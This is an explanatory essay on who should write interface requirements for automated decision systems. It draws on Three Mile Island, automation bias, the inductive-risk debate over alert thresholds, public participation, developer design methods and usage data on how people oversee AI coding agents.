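# Who should set the requirements for interfaces between people and automated cognitive systems

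## What an interface requirement is and why automation makes it matter

A human-machine interface is everything a person uses to perceive what an automated system is doing and to act on it, including displays, alerts, explanations, controls and approval prompts. In a cockpit it includes the warnings and the autopilot's switches, and in a hospital it includes the screen where a nurse reads a risk score and the button she uses to reject it. An interface requirement is a written, checkable statement of what such an interface must show, allow, prevent or achieve. "The display should be clear" does not qualify, because two inspectors could disagree about whether a display meets it. It is not obvious who should write the requirements, and the choice matters because whoever writes them decides much of what the person at the screen can notice, question and stop.

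### The valve light at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to release some of it, as designed. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

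The control room had a single red light for this valve. *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980), a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inquiry into the accident, describes how the light worked. It came on when the control system sent the valve an electrical signal to open and went out when the system sent the signal to close, whatever the valve's actual position. The operators took a dark light to mean that the valve had shut, when it meant only that the system had sent the command to close. Their training had conditioned them to read the light this way, and the label beside it also equated "on" with "open".

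Having ruled out the valve, the crew had to find another explanation for the other instrument readings. The water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure, and their training had taught them above all never to let that tank fill completely. Emergency cooling had started automatically at about two minutes. They cut it from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, according to the 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. There were clues that the relief valve was open. The pipe downstream of it was at about 280 degrees Fahrenheit, compared with 220 at the neighbouring safety valves, but the valve had leaked before the accident, so the operators expected a hot pipe, and nobody had given them a figure for how hot was too hot. The gauges for the tank into which the water was draining were on a panel outside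 the main operating area. The crew came to suspect a leak in one of the steam generators and isolated it. Pressure in the reactor building then dipped a little, which seemed to confirm their suspicion. At 138 minutes they finally reinterpreted the pipe temperatures and closed a second valve in the same line, and the building pressure dropped immediately.

To find out how far the control room was to blame, Malone and colleagues built a full-scale mock-up from 280 photographs and had the crew from that morning direct a walkthrough of their actions. They also checked the panels against human-engineering criteria of the kind used for military equipment. On the panels for the reactor coolant, the pressuriser and the secondary system, the displays failed 91 per cent of the applicable criteria. An operator at the fifth percentile of height, standing at the front panels, could not see 503 of the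 1,900 displays on the vertical panels behind. The operators had made about 800 changes to the labels on their own initiative. Malone and colleagues concluded that the human errors came from equipment design, the presentation of information, emergency procedures and training, not from deficiencies in the operators.

The President's Commission put more blame on the operators. It agreed that nobody had adequately designed the control room for managing an accident. More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages, the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind. But the Commission also named inappropriate operator action as the main factor that turned an incident into a serious accident, and it found that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone. The damage therefore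 resulted from the light combined with training that had taught the operators to focus too much on one water level. Still, the crew closed the leak as soon as they suspected the valve, and a light wired to the valve's real position would probably have made them suspect it two hours earlier.

A US military standard on human engineering, MIL-STD-1472B, already contained the missing requirement. It barred designers from using an unlit signal to indicate readiness or completion, and required that a change on a display signify "changes in functional status rather than results of control actuation alone". The valve light had the defect that this standard ruled out. But the standard governed military equipment, and this was a civil power station, so the requirement did not reach the people who needed it. Other requirements did reach them, but did little good. The Division of Reactor Licensing's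 *Control Room Design Considerations* (1969) gave the government's reviewers minimum requirements to take into account when they assessed a control room, which is somewhat at odds with the verdict of Malone and colleagues that the regulator and the industry had "virtually ignored" human error. The regulator later built a full review process for control-room design. The utility's training programme complied in full with government standards, yet Malone and colleagues still found it deficient.

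### What is left for the person to do

An operator who holds the level of a tank steady by hand feels each disturbance. In *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan recounts how computers began to take over control loops like this one in the late 1950s, leaving the operator to set the target and monitor the result. Engineers call this supervisory control. Pilots of modern aircraft also work this way, programming the machine instead of flying it continuously as they once did. Since a supervisor no longer controls the process directly, nearly everything she knows about it comes through the interface. Sheridan also connects supervisory control to trust, because how much people delegate depends on how well they think the computer can handle the task. Getting that estimate right is a design problem as well as a matter of the operator's attitude.

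The computer in that history was holding a level or a heading. Cognitive automation is the automation of judgement, diagnosis, planning or decisions, rather than physical work alone, and it changes what people supervise. At Three Mile Island the crew still had to make the diagnosis themselves, and they did it badly because they had bad information. When software makes the diagnosis, a person supervises its conclusion. She needs an accurate gauge to check a water level, but to check a conclusion she needs the evidence behind it or an independent view of the case, and time to use either.

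A machine can take over this to different degrees, which do not all lie on one scale. Sheridan and William Verplank had earlier described ten levels of automation, each giving the computer more control and the human less. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that a designer can automate separately, each on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision, and carrying out the action. The rest of this section uses the example of an AI system that ranks patients in an emergency department. The system might collect every patient's vital signs by itself, estimate each patient's risk, and propose an order of treatment, while a nurse decides whether to follow that order and calls the patients in. The first function is then fully automatic,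 the last is fully manual, and the other two are somewhere in between.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a tool for deciding what to automate, and they judged each option first by its effect on people's workload, their grasp of what is happening, their complacency and the decay of their skills. The model also helps work out what an interface has to do. If the machine gathers the information, the nurse needs to know which readings are missing or stale. If it also analyses them, she needs some sign of how reliable the estimate is. If it acts, she needs confirmation that the action took effect and a way to reverse it. An override does not help much if the display next to it is wrong, as Three Mile Island showed. In the model's terms, the automated action there was the right one, and the emergency cooling came on when it should have. The operators had the authority to override it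 and did so based on a false picture of the plant.

*Ironies of Automation*, a short 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the best-known account of why this gets harder as machines improve. Writing about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see operators as unreliable and try to replace them. But designers leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the difficult ones. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of duties, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

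Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed both to take over from automation and to monitor it. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who has spent months monitoring is close to a novice at manual control, yet she has to take over when the process is misbehaving and needs an expert. She also lacks the knowledge of the plant's current state that she would have built up at the controls, and has to reconstruct it under time pressure. Monitoring is difficult because, as vigilance research had already shown, even motivated people cannot keep up effective attention for much more than half an hour to a source on which almost nothing happens. Another difficulty applies more to cognitive automation than to the control of valves. A company installs a computer to make decisions because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, so the person cannot verify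 those decisions as they are made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the largest investment in training the human.

Bainbridge's argument is about the cases in which the machine fails and a person is supposed to catch the failure. She did not claim that less automation is always safer, and that doesn't follow from her argument, since many automated functions fail less often than the people they replaced.

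Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, as when a nurse leaves a patient ninth in the queue because the software put him there. It also includes missing what the system failed to flag, as when a nurse does not look in on a deteriorating patient because no alert has sounded. Experimenters have found the bias in trained professionals as well as in novices, so hiring better people is unlikely to remove it. Reducing it therefore depends on the design of the task and the interface, which somebody has to specify.

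### Three ways of writing the same demand

Suppose a hospital worries that the ranking system will sometimes place a very sick patient too low, and that the nurses will accept the ranking. The hospital could respond with three different kinds of requirement. The figures in the examples are invented.

A feature requirement names a specific element:

> Beside each patient's rank, the screen shall show the time of the latest vital signs used to calculate it, in red if they are more than 30 minutes old.

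An inspector can check a feature requirement in a minute by looking at the screen, and a developer knows exactly what to build. But a required element can be present and still be useless. The panel at Three Mile Island would have satisfied a rule requiring an indicator light for the relief valve. Whoever writes a feature requirement has to know beforehand which feature will help, and if they guess wrong, everyone who complies has to build the wrong feature.

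A performance requirement states a result and leaves the design open:

> In a simulated shift at normal workload, triage nurses using the system shall identify, within ten minutes, at least nine in ten of the patients it has ranked too low.

This requirement directly addresses what the hospital cares about, and it lets a developer find a better solution than a red timestamp. But it takes far more work to check, because somebody must recruit nurses, build realistic cases, decide which rankings count as too low, and justify choosing nine in ten over eight or ten. If the simulated shift is easier than a real one on a winter night, the system can pass the test and still be inadequate for real patients.

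A process requirement prescribes how the developer must work:

> Before release, the developer shall observe at least 20 triage nurses, from at least three hospitals, using the system on cases that include wrong rankings, and shall record every error and what it changed in response.

An auditor checks the records. Whoever writes the requirement doesn't need to know the right feature or threshold, which is an advantage when nobody knows it yet. But a developer can follow and document every step and still release a poor interface.

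Actual requirements do not always fit a single kind. The military clause about functional status restricts what any indicator may mean, without specifying a particular light or screen or setting a target for operator performance. It is closest to a feature requirement, but it would also apply to displays invented after the committee wrote it. The kind matters because it determines whether the author must know what works, be able to measure it, or be able to audit someone else's effort.

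### Who could write them

Six parties have a plausible claim to set these requirements. The developer writes the first requirements for any system, if only by deciding what to build. A regulator can make requirements binding on every developer. Standards committees, mostly of engineers and company representatives, write the detailed technical standards that regulators and buyers then cite. Operators, who use the system at work, and other experts in their field know what the job demands in practice. The public includes the patients and passengers who bear the consequences but don't operate the system. The buyer, such as a hospital, airline or government department, can refuse to pay for an interface that doesn't meet its terms. These parties differ in what they know, what they stand to gain, whose consent they can claim, and how fast they can move. At Three Mile Island, several parties knew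 of dangers that those with the power to act did not address. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the control room, recognised the danger of too many alarms while designing it but never resolved the problem. A control room operator complained to his superiors about the room after an incident in April 1978, and the utility took no corrective action. The reactor's manufacturer and the regulator had both investigated a similar stuck valve at another plant, Davis-Besse, in 1977, but neither told the utilities what operators should do.

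### When nobody has fixed the tasks in advance

Requirements can be written for a control room or a triage screen because somebody can list what the user will be doing. Malone and colleagues traced the missing and misplaced displays to the lack of a detailed analysis of what information each operator task required. That analysis is the discipline's standard starting point, and it depends on having a list of tasks.

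A general-purpose agent has no such list. It is an AI system that takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries it out over many steps, using whatever software it can reach, such as a browser, a mailbox or a company's payment system. One user asks it to book travel and the next asks it to reorganise a database. It may perform all four of Parasuraman's functions in a single job, and the division of labour can shift halfway through, when the user stops reading each step and starts approving them in batches. The user is often not a trained operator. She may be delegating the task because she doesn't know how to do it, in which case she lacks the skill from the start, whereas Bainbridge's operators lost it over months.

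This affects each kind of requirement differently. A feature requirement tied to a task, like the timestamp on vital signs, can't be written without knowing the task. A performance requirement needs test cases, and any sample of tasks will leave out most of what people go on to ask for. A process requirement to test with representative users doesn't settle whom those users should represent. The agent also writes part of its own interface. Its summary of what it has done is a display that a model composes on the spot, so no inspector can approve the wording beforehand.

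Some requirements can still be written without a task list, because they concern the relation between the person and the system whatever the job. An author can require that the agent ask before any action it cannot undo, or that a stop command take effect within a stated number of seconds. The military clause also still applies, with very little rewording. When an agent reports that it has issued a refund, the report may rest on a confirmation from the bank, or only on the fact that the agent sent the request. A user looking at the word "done" cannot tell which, just as the crew in Pennsylvania could not tell from a dark light. But requirements this general don't settle which actions in a particular hospital or bank are too serious to take without asking, and the developer of a general-purpose system is poorly placed to know. The organisation that puts the agent to work, or the people working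 beside it, must therefore specify some of the requirements.

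## Which parts of a requirement are technical and which are value judgements

Each of the three triage requirements contained a number that somebody had to pick: 30 minutes before a reading counts as old, nine in ten wrong rankings caught, 20 nurses observed. An engineer asked to defend such a number may find plenty of evidence, but evidence alone can't settle it, because she also has to decide how bad one kind of error is compared with another. If requirements were entirely technical, it would make sense to leave them to the best experts. The easiest way to see how far they are technical is to work out one requirement in full.

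### An illustration: when should a system alert its user?

Suppose the hospital's system also monitors patients in the waiting room and estimates the probability that each one is deteriorating. The hospital has to decide how high that estimate must be before the system alerts a nurse. The figures in this example are invented.

There are two possible mistakes. A false alarm sends the nurse to a patient who is fine, at a cost of C_FA. A miss leaves a deteriorating patient in a chair, at a cost of C_miss. Correct decisions count as costing nothing. Call the estimated probability p. If the system alerts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Alerting is the cheaper choice when

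p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

Collecting the terms in p on the left gives p × (C_FA + C_miss) > C_FA, so the system should alert when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

This applies the Bayes criterion, under which a rational agent chooses the action with the best expected outcome. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) pointed out in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that only the ratios between the values matter. The hospital therefore only has to say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss, without assigning an absolute value to an overlooked patient. If the answer is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If it is 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

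The number of alerts this produces depends on how well the software distinguishes the two groups of patients. Suppose it gives every patient a score, and the scores of stable and deteriorating patients form two bell curves of equal width, with the deteriorating patients' curve further up the scale. The distance between the peaks, measured in standard deviations, is called d' ("d-prime"). At a d' of 0, the scores don't distinguish the groups. The d' assumed here is 2, which means a randomly chosen deteriorating patient outscores a randomly chosen stable one about 92 times in 100.

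In a group of 10,000 patients of whom 2 per cent are deteriorating, 200 are deteriorating and 9,800 are stable. If the peak for stable patients is at 0 and the other is at 2, a deteriorating patient is e^(2x − 2) times as likely as a stable one to have a score of x. Before the score is known, the odds that a patient is deteriorating are 1 to 49. Multiplying these odds by e^(2x − 2) gives the odds for a patient with that score, and the system should alert when they exceed C_FA/C_miss, which is the same rule written in odds. If C_miss/C_FA is 50, the alert sounds for scores above 0.99, which includes about 16.1 per cent of the stable patients and 84.4 per cent of the deteriorating ones. If it is 10, the cut-off rises to 1.79, and the shares fall to 3.6 and 58.1 per cent.

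| A miss counts as | Alert when p exceeds | Alerts | Genuine | False | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false alarms | 2.0% | about 1,750 | 169 | 1,579 | 31 |
| 10 false alarms | 9.1% | about 470 | 116 | 356 | 84 |

The software and the patients are the same in both rows. The only difference is a judgement about how bad a missed patient is compared with a false alarm. That change leaves 53 more patients unnoticed and spares the nurses about 1,220 false alarms, or roughly 23 for each additional patient missed. Someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms will reject the change, and someone who thinks it is as bad as 10 will accept it, without either of them making an arithmetic error.

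Better software narrows this disagreement by making fewer errors, but the hospital still has to choose a ratio. At a d' of 3, a ratio of 50 produces about 850 alerts and 13 misses, while a ratio of 10 produces about 375 alerts and 33 misses.

### What ergonomics can and cannot settle

The calculation holds only if a nurse acts on every alert. With the more sensitive setting, about nine in ten alerts are false, and nurses who learn this may start to ignore the alerts. Whether they do, how quickly, and whether a different sound or a one-line explanation would help are questions of fact for ergonomics, also called human factors, which studies how people work with equipment.

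The answer could reverse the choice. If nurses followed up only 60 per cent of the alerts at the sensitive setting, they would reach about 101 of the 200 deteriorating patients, fewer than the 116 they would reach at the stricter setting if they followed up every alert. The break-even point is about 69 per cent. These figures assume that nurses skip alerts at random; experienced nurses who can tell which ones to skip would do better. So a hospital that chooses the sensitive setting because it gives great weight to avoiding missed patients could end up missing more of them, and it could not discover this by reflecting on its values.

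Research can also supply much of the information needed to judge how bad an overlooked patient is relative to a false alarm. If each false alarm takes three minutes, false alarms use up about 79 hours of nursing time at the sensitive setting and about 18 at the stricter one. Clinical records can show how many overlooked patients come to serious harm and what the nurses would otherwise have been doing. But somebody still has to weigh hours taken from many patients against serious harm to a few, and no experiment can determine how much each should count. Asking the nurses which setting they prefer would not determine it either, since users sometimes prefer the interface with which they perform worse.

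### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science have argued for seventy years about whether facts can be established without value judgements. If they can't, experts can't simply establish the facts and leave somebody else to supply the ratio.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientific method itself requires value judgements. Many people had already said that values influence science because scientists choose what to study or are only human. Rudner thought these arguments weak, since a critic could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts and that personal bias is a fault to correct. He argued instead from the fact that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong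 it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The familiar 5 per cent level of statistical significance is a decision of this kind, though habit has made it look like a technical constant. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of error in moving from evidence to a conclusion.

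Ergonomists face the same decision when they recommend a requirement. Suppose that in a small trial nurses respond to more alerts when the screen shows the reason for each one, but the difference could be due to chance. Requiring the explanation too soon may burden every hospital with a useless feature, and waiting for a larger trial may leave patients unprotected for years. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article in the journal *Ergonomics*, describes the whole discipline as "strangely quiet" on AI, partly because its researchers hold themselves to the highest standards of evidence before they recommend anything. It argues that dismissing a real effect as chance can be worse than accepting a false one. That may well be right, but it is a value judgement about which error is worse, and ergonomists have no special authority to make it.

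Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 and extended it to choices that scientists make earlier on, such as how to classify ambiguous evidence. She maintained that a role for values "does not eliminate the requirement for good arguments" (quoted in Henschen, *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*). Her extension matters for software that learns from past cases. Before the triage system could estimate anything, somebody had to label each patient in the old records as deteriorating or stable, and some cases were borderline. If the labellers marked the borderline cases as stable, the system's probability estimates will be a little lower, and the nurse will not know that anyone made that choice.

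### Reporting probabilities and leaving the values to others

Jeffrey's paper was a reply to Rudner. He agreed that anyone who accepts a hypothesis must make a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should therefore not accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably, but not certainly, free of live virus. Whether "probably" is good enough depends on whether a doctor is about to inject a child or a vet is about to inject a pet monkey, and nothing in the hypothesis specifies which. A scientist who pronounces the batch safe or unsafe once and for all is bound to get it wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is then wrong for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give both of them the probability, and let each apply their own values. (He also allowed that the scientist could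 make a separate decision for each use.)

Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He said that reporting a probability of 7 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 7 per cent, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. He admitted that this created some difficulty for his own account, and that physics textbooks do not print a probability beside each law.

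A hospital could follow Jeffrey's proposal by showing a percentage beside each patient's name and having no alerts. But an alert is meant to interrupt a nurse who is looking at something else, which a percentage on a screen across the room can't do. If the designer colours the high percentages red or shows only the top ten names, she reintroduces a threshold. An alert with an adjustable threshold is a compromise, but the developer must still choose the default setting. In a hospital where nobody changes it, the developer's value judgement determines when nurses are alerted.

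In the illustration, a default setting increases a hospital's losses when the hospital weighs misses differently. These losses are measured in false alarms, with each miss counted as the number of false alarms the hospital thinks it is worth. A hospital that believes in a ratio of 10 but runs at a factory setting of 50 loses the equivalent of about 1,890 false alarms, compared with about 1,190 at its own setting. A hospital that believes in 50 but runs at 10 loses about 4,540, compared with 3,140. Jeffrey's vaccine example likewise imposes one verdict on users who have different things at stake.

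I think Jeffrey's view holds up better here than one might expect, though, because software can separate the estimate from the decision in a way that a scientific paper often can't. The developer could ship the alert with no threshold, so that it doesn't work until the hospital enters one. She could supply a table like the one above, showing the alerts and misses to expect at each setting, and the hospital could record who chose the setting and why. A requirement to do this could be checked, and it would move the largest value judgement out of the code and to a named person. There would still be value judgements in the labels, and the developer would still decide how to word the question. The hospital would also have to decide whose values the threshold should reflect, since the people waiting for treatment are neither its managers nor its software supplier.

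### Fiorino's case for asking lay people

In 1989 Daniel Fiorino, then an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, set out what became the standard list of reasons for involving the public in technical decisions. Webler and Tuler (1998), in *How To Do Environmental Decision Making*, summarise the reasons as normative, substantive and instrumental, and note that opponents of public involvement argue on the same three grounds.

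The normative argument is that in a democracy the people affected by a decision should have a part in it, whether or not they improve it. A miss harms patients, so they have a claim to a say in how much a miss counts. Fiorino's agency faced a similar question in 1983, when it had to set a limit on arsenic from a smelter near Tacoma, in Washington state. It estimated about four extra cases of lung cancer a year at existing emissions and about one with the best available controls. According to Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, requiring those controls would have closed the plant, on which the local economy depended. Toxicologists can estimate the number of cancers, but toxicology can't determine how many jobs are worth losing to prevent one. The agency held three public workshops on the problem. Critics objected that it was passing the decision to the community, and the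 smelter closed in 1985 for economic reasons before anyone had to decide.

A regulator answerable to an elected government also represents the public to some extent, so the normative argument does not establish that members of the public must take part directly. Fiorino complained that in practice this kind of representation favours organised groups with money and lawyers. But he thought it neither legal nor desirable to give the final decision to a randomly selected panel of citizens.

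The substantive argument is that lay people know things that experts miss. Someone who has spent a night in an emergency department may know that patients play down their pain, or give up and go home, and neither appears in the vital signs. Lay people may also judge by different standards. They often worry more about a nearby waste site than about radon in their homes, although the radon is the greater danger. *Technical and Democratic Values in Risk Analysis* (Fiorino, 1989) argues that this is not irrational, because people also care about what a risk does to a community, which a count of expected deaths leaves out. The formula for the alert similarly counts only how many patients are missed, even if most of them are people who speak little English and could not describe their symptoms. A patient might reasonably find that worse than a larger number of misses spread evenly.

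Expert facts and public values are hard to separate here. If the public is consulted only at the end, to choose between a ratio of 50 and one of 10, it has to accept the analysts' assumptions that there are two kinds of error and that every miss counts the same. Fiorino criticised the habit of consulting people only on what remains after the experts have finished, because the important choices are often made in designing the analysis. In a 1996 report on risk, the US National Academies likewise observed that judgements and values determine which dangers anyone measures as risks. So the people who choose the ratio should also be able to question which errors the analysts have counted.

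The instrumental argument is that participation helps an agency get its decision accepted and stay out of court. This seems to me the weakest of the three arguments. Fiorino reports that when the US Army Corps of Engineers opened up its planning in the 1970s, people rated the process highly but still opposed the projects. An organisation that consults people only to get their agreement also has little reason to change anything when they disagree.

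### The case for leaving requirements to specialists

However, a requirement also has to work, and most people don't know what makes one work. As the example of the nurses who ignore alerts shows, a humane-sounding demand such as "never miss a patient" can lead to more missed patients. The public can state an aim, but *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that engineers need specific guidelines, clear examples and criteria for assessing their work, which general principles don't supply. Specialist knowledge also has gaps. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) criticises the standard models in the field for assuming one person and one machine, when teams share the work in a hospital or an emergency operation and step in and out of each other's roles. But it took specialists to identify that gap, using field studies of how such teams work.

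I think coherence is a stronger argument, because requirements compete with one another, above all for the user's attention. If the cardiologists, the patients' association, the insurer and the nurses' union each ask for one sensible alert, users can end up noticing none of them. Most of the alarms at Three Mile Island were probably reasonable individually. Somebody has to be able to refuse a reasonable request because of its effect on the rest of the interface, which is hard in a process that gives every group something.

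Specialists should also be faster than a public consultation, since they don't have to recruit and brief anyone first, but they can take longer if they wait for conclusive evidence. If the complaint that ergonomists have been silent on AI is fair, their record on speed is mixed.

*Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* borrows its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, under which an accountable actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. A standing body of specialists can meet that definition, but a panel of citizens disbands after its work, and nobody can call it back when the alert fails. Specialists also fall short of the definition if they hide a value judgement in a technical setting, because nobody can ask them to justify a choice that nobody knows they made.

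These arguments support letting specialists draft and test requirements and veto any that don't work, but not letting them set the ratio. Knowing how nurses respond to false alarms doesn't qualify someone to decide how much a missed patient matters, and the interface is no less coherent if somebody else sets the ratio.

### Engineers and lawyers working together

In *Framing Human-Automation Regulation*, first presented at a law conference in 2017, Canellas, Miller and colleagues (2020) propose that cognitive engineers, their own profession, work with lawyers. Cognitive engineers design technology together with the training and operations around it, and lawyers design the rules that govern the same systems. The paper argues that neither profession can do its part well alone. It organises their joint work around five questions: what makes these systems complex, how to define and classify them,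 how transparent they should be to operators and regulators, who is responsible for what they do, and how they fail.

The questions about complexity and failure are largely matters for engineers. The question about definitions affects more than vocabulary, because legal duties come to depend on the answer. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a later article by two of the same engineers, Canellas and Haga, called the levels of automation used by the US road safety regulator a liability for both the design and the regulation of self-driving cars. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article, draws lessons about systems that combine people and machines from the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, and sorts the lessons into technological design, human dynamics and organisational dynamics.

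Engineers and lawyers need each other most on questions of responsibility. *Have robot, will legislate* (2017), a report on the conference, records Canellas explaining that most US states put liability on the driver of a partly automated car. The driver cannot test the software for defects, though she may still deserve blame for ordering the car through a blizzard. Liability rules also affect the design, because they change what each error costs the party that sets the threshold. Suppose the courts make the developer of the triage system pay for missed patients, while the hospital absorbs the cost of false alarms. The developer then has a reason to set the ratio well above 50, whatever the nurses or the patients would have chosen. The extra alerts could lead the nurses to stop responding, which a lawyer might not foresee, just as an engineer might not foresee the developer's incentive.

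## How developers set interface requirements themselves

Developers decide what the first version of an interface will show and allow, before regulators, courts or customers have anything to examine. Human factors specialists have a fairly standard procedure for doing this well. Developers identify the future users, study the decisions their work involves, divide that work between person and machine, write the requirements, build a prototype and test it.

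### From an interview question to a written requirement

*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow. McDermott and colleagues wrote it for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, because developers rarely used the published research on how people and automation work together. The guide condenses that research into general requirements under ten themes, including observability, predictability and directability. Developers adapt these requirements to their own systems.

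The developer first finds people who have recently done the job or trained others to do it. McDermott and colleagues ask for at least three to five in each role, so a system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager needs at least nine interviews. Interviewing several people in each role stops one person's odd experience from shaping the design, but this is far too few people to show how often a problem comes up. The interviewees have also all done the job or taught it, so a developer who followed the guide for the triage system would interview nurses and not patients.

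The next step is cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for identifying the decisions people make in their work and the cues and strategies they use. In the guide, this is a 90-minute interview. In the first half-hour, the interviewer describes the planned system, asks which of the person's main tasks are mentally hardest, and asks about a difficult situation they have faced. The remaining hour is for questions tied to the themes. Interviewers keep asking about specific occasions, because experts tend to speak vaguely to avoid boring the listener.

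The directability theme covers whether people can redirect the machine's resources, activities and priorities. The interviewer asks about a time when the person had to improvise a plan quickly, and then what she would need to understand to direct the machine's response. In interviews about a planning tool for Army battalion staff, one interviewee wanted to be able to override the software's analysis of a route using the intelligence officer's knowledge. For example, a dry creek bed might be impassable after three days of rain. The analysts label each such statement by theme and compare it with the general requirements, one of which is that the operator must be able to redirect the system when she knows something its algorithms don't cover.

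The last step is to make the general requirement specific. For an automated telescope, McDermott and colleagues turn a general demand for redirection into two requirements: the operator can change the scan pattern, and she can redirect the telescope if it starts to close its dome. The same treatment of the creek bed might produce something like this (the wording and the figure are invented):

> The planning tool shall let the intelligence officer mark any stretch of a route as impassable, and shall recalculate the affected movement times within one minute.

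An inspector could check that, but not the general version. McDermott and colleagues warn that their general requirements are deliberately broad and may contradict one another. One is that the automation behave predictably "under all circumstances", which no test could establish.

The interviews also help developers divide work between people and the tool. The interviewer asks what people would want a digital team member to do for them and what they would not. One battalion interviewee wanted the tool to send a change of orders only to the staff section it concerned and to leave the decision to that section. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, this automates information handling and keeps the choice with a person. This answer doesn't establish whether anyone would notice if the tool sent the order to the wrong section.

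For the prototype stage, McDermott and colleagues tried out a structured evaluation in July 2017 on a system for commanding several unmanned vehicles at once. The evaluation found that a progress bar showing what the software was working on was a strength, but that some automatically started plans appeared in a list with no explanation, so the user had to investigate why. The team began with a questionnaire, but the answers grew shorter and poorer as it went on, so they recommend interviews at this stage too. This kind of evaluation finds gaps with few resources, but it relies on what users say about the system. Testing whether they would notice the system's mistakes requires planting some and counting how many they catch.

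The developer controls every step of the process. For the Army tool, the team chose six of the ten themes before interviewing the staff. The guide suggests that a team short of time could keep the themes that came up most often, which could miss a rare but dangerous failure that interviewees mention once or not at all. The guide also says interviewers should reassure people that the automation will not replace them, though the developer usually cannot keep that promise. Some developers go further and bring in professionals as co-designers, but even an experienced developer can misjudge its users, as Boeing did with its assumptions about pilots.

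### Interfaces for stepping in briefly

Some of the requirements developers most need have little evidence behind them. Herrmann (2026) proposes in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people should be able to change an automated system's behaviour for a limited time or a single case, after which it resumes normal operation. He contrasts this with an emergency stop, which shuts the process down, and with reconfiguration, which changes it permanently. His clearest example is automatic braking in lorries. Cars joining a motorway just ahead of a lorry can trigger unwanted braking, so some drivers turn the system off and occasionally forget to turn it back on. A button that suspended the system for a preset time would avoid that danger.

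Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels by the mental effort they take. The easiest is to pause a process or reject a single decision, and the hardest is to influence several connected processes while keeping track of the side effects. He also requires the interface to give people the information they need to decide whether to intervene, and to make clear when an intervention begins and ends and who is in control meanwhile. The controls must be quick to reach, and users must be able to end an intervention quickly and undo its effects where necessary. The system must also record interventions so that engineers can reconfigure it if people keep making the same correction.

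These demands are sensible, but Herrmann says that no empirical studies had derived such requirements. He based his own on general design principles and the six levels on a theory of how people plan their actions. He posted the chapter in July 2026, but its latest web references date from February 2024, so his statement may not cover the newest work. He says evidence is scarce because nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, and because people intervene in response to rare, unforeseen problems that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

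### Revising the interface from usage data

AI agents give developers a way around the second difficulty, because people often intervene while using them and the software can record these interventions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows what a developer can learn from such records. Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code by default asked its user to approve each action.

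The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but these came from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. They also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. These covered many more kinds of work, but the researchers could examine only individual actions, not whole sessions. Privacy constraints kept them from reading the underlying conversations, so they had Claude do the classifying.

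Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concluded that experienced users stop checking every step but watch the agent and intervene when needed. It argued that a rule requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively. The company therefore opposes a feature requirement and prefers something closer to a performance requirement.

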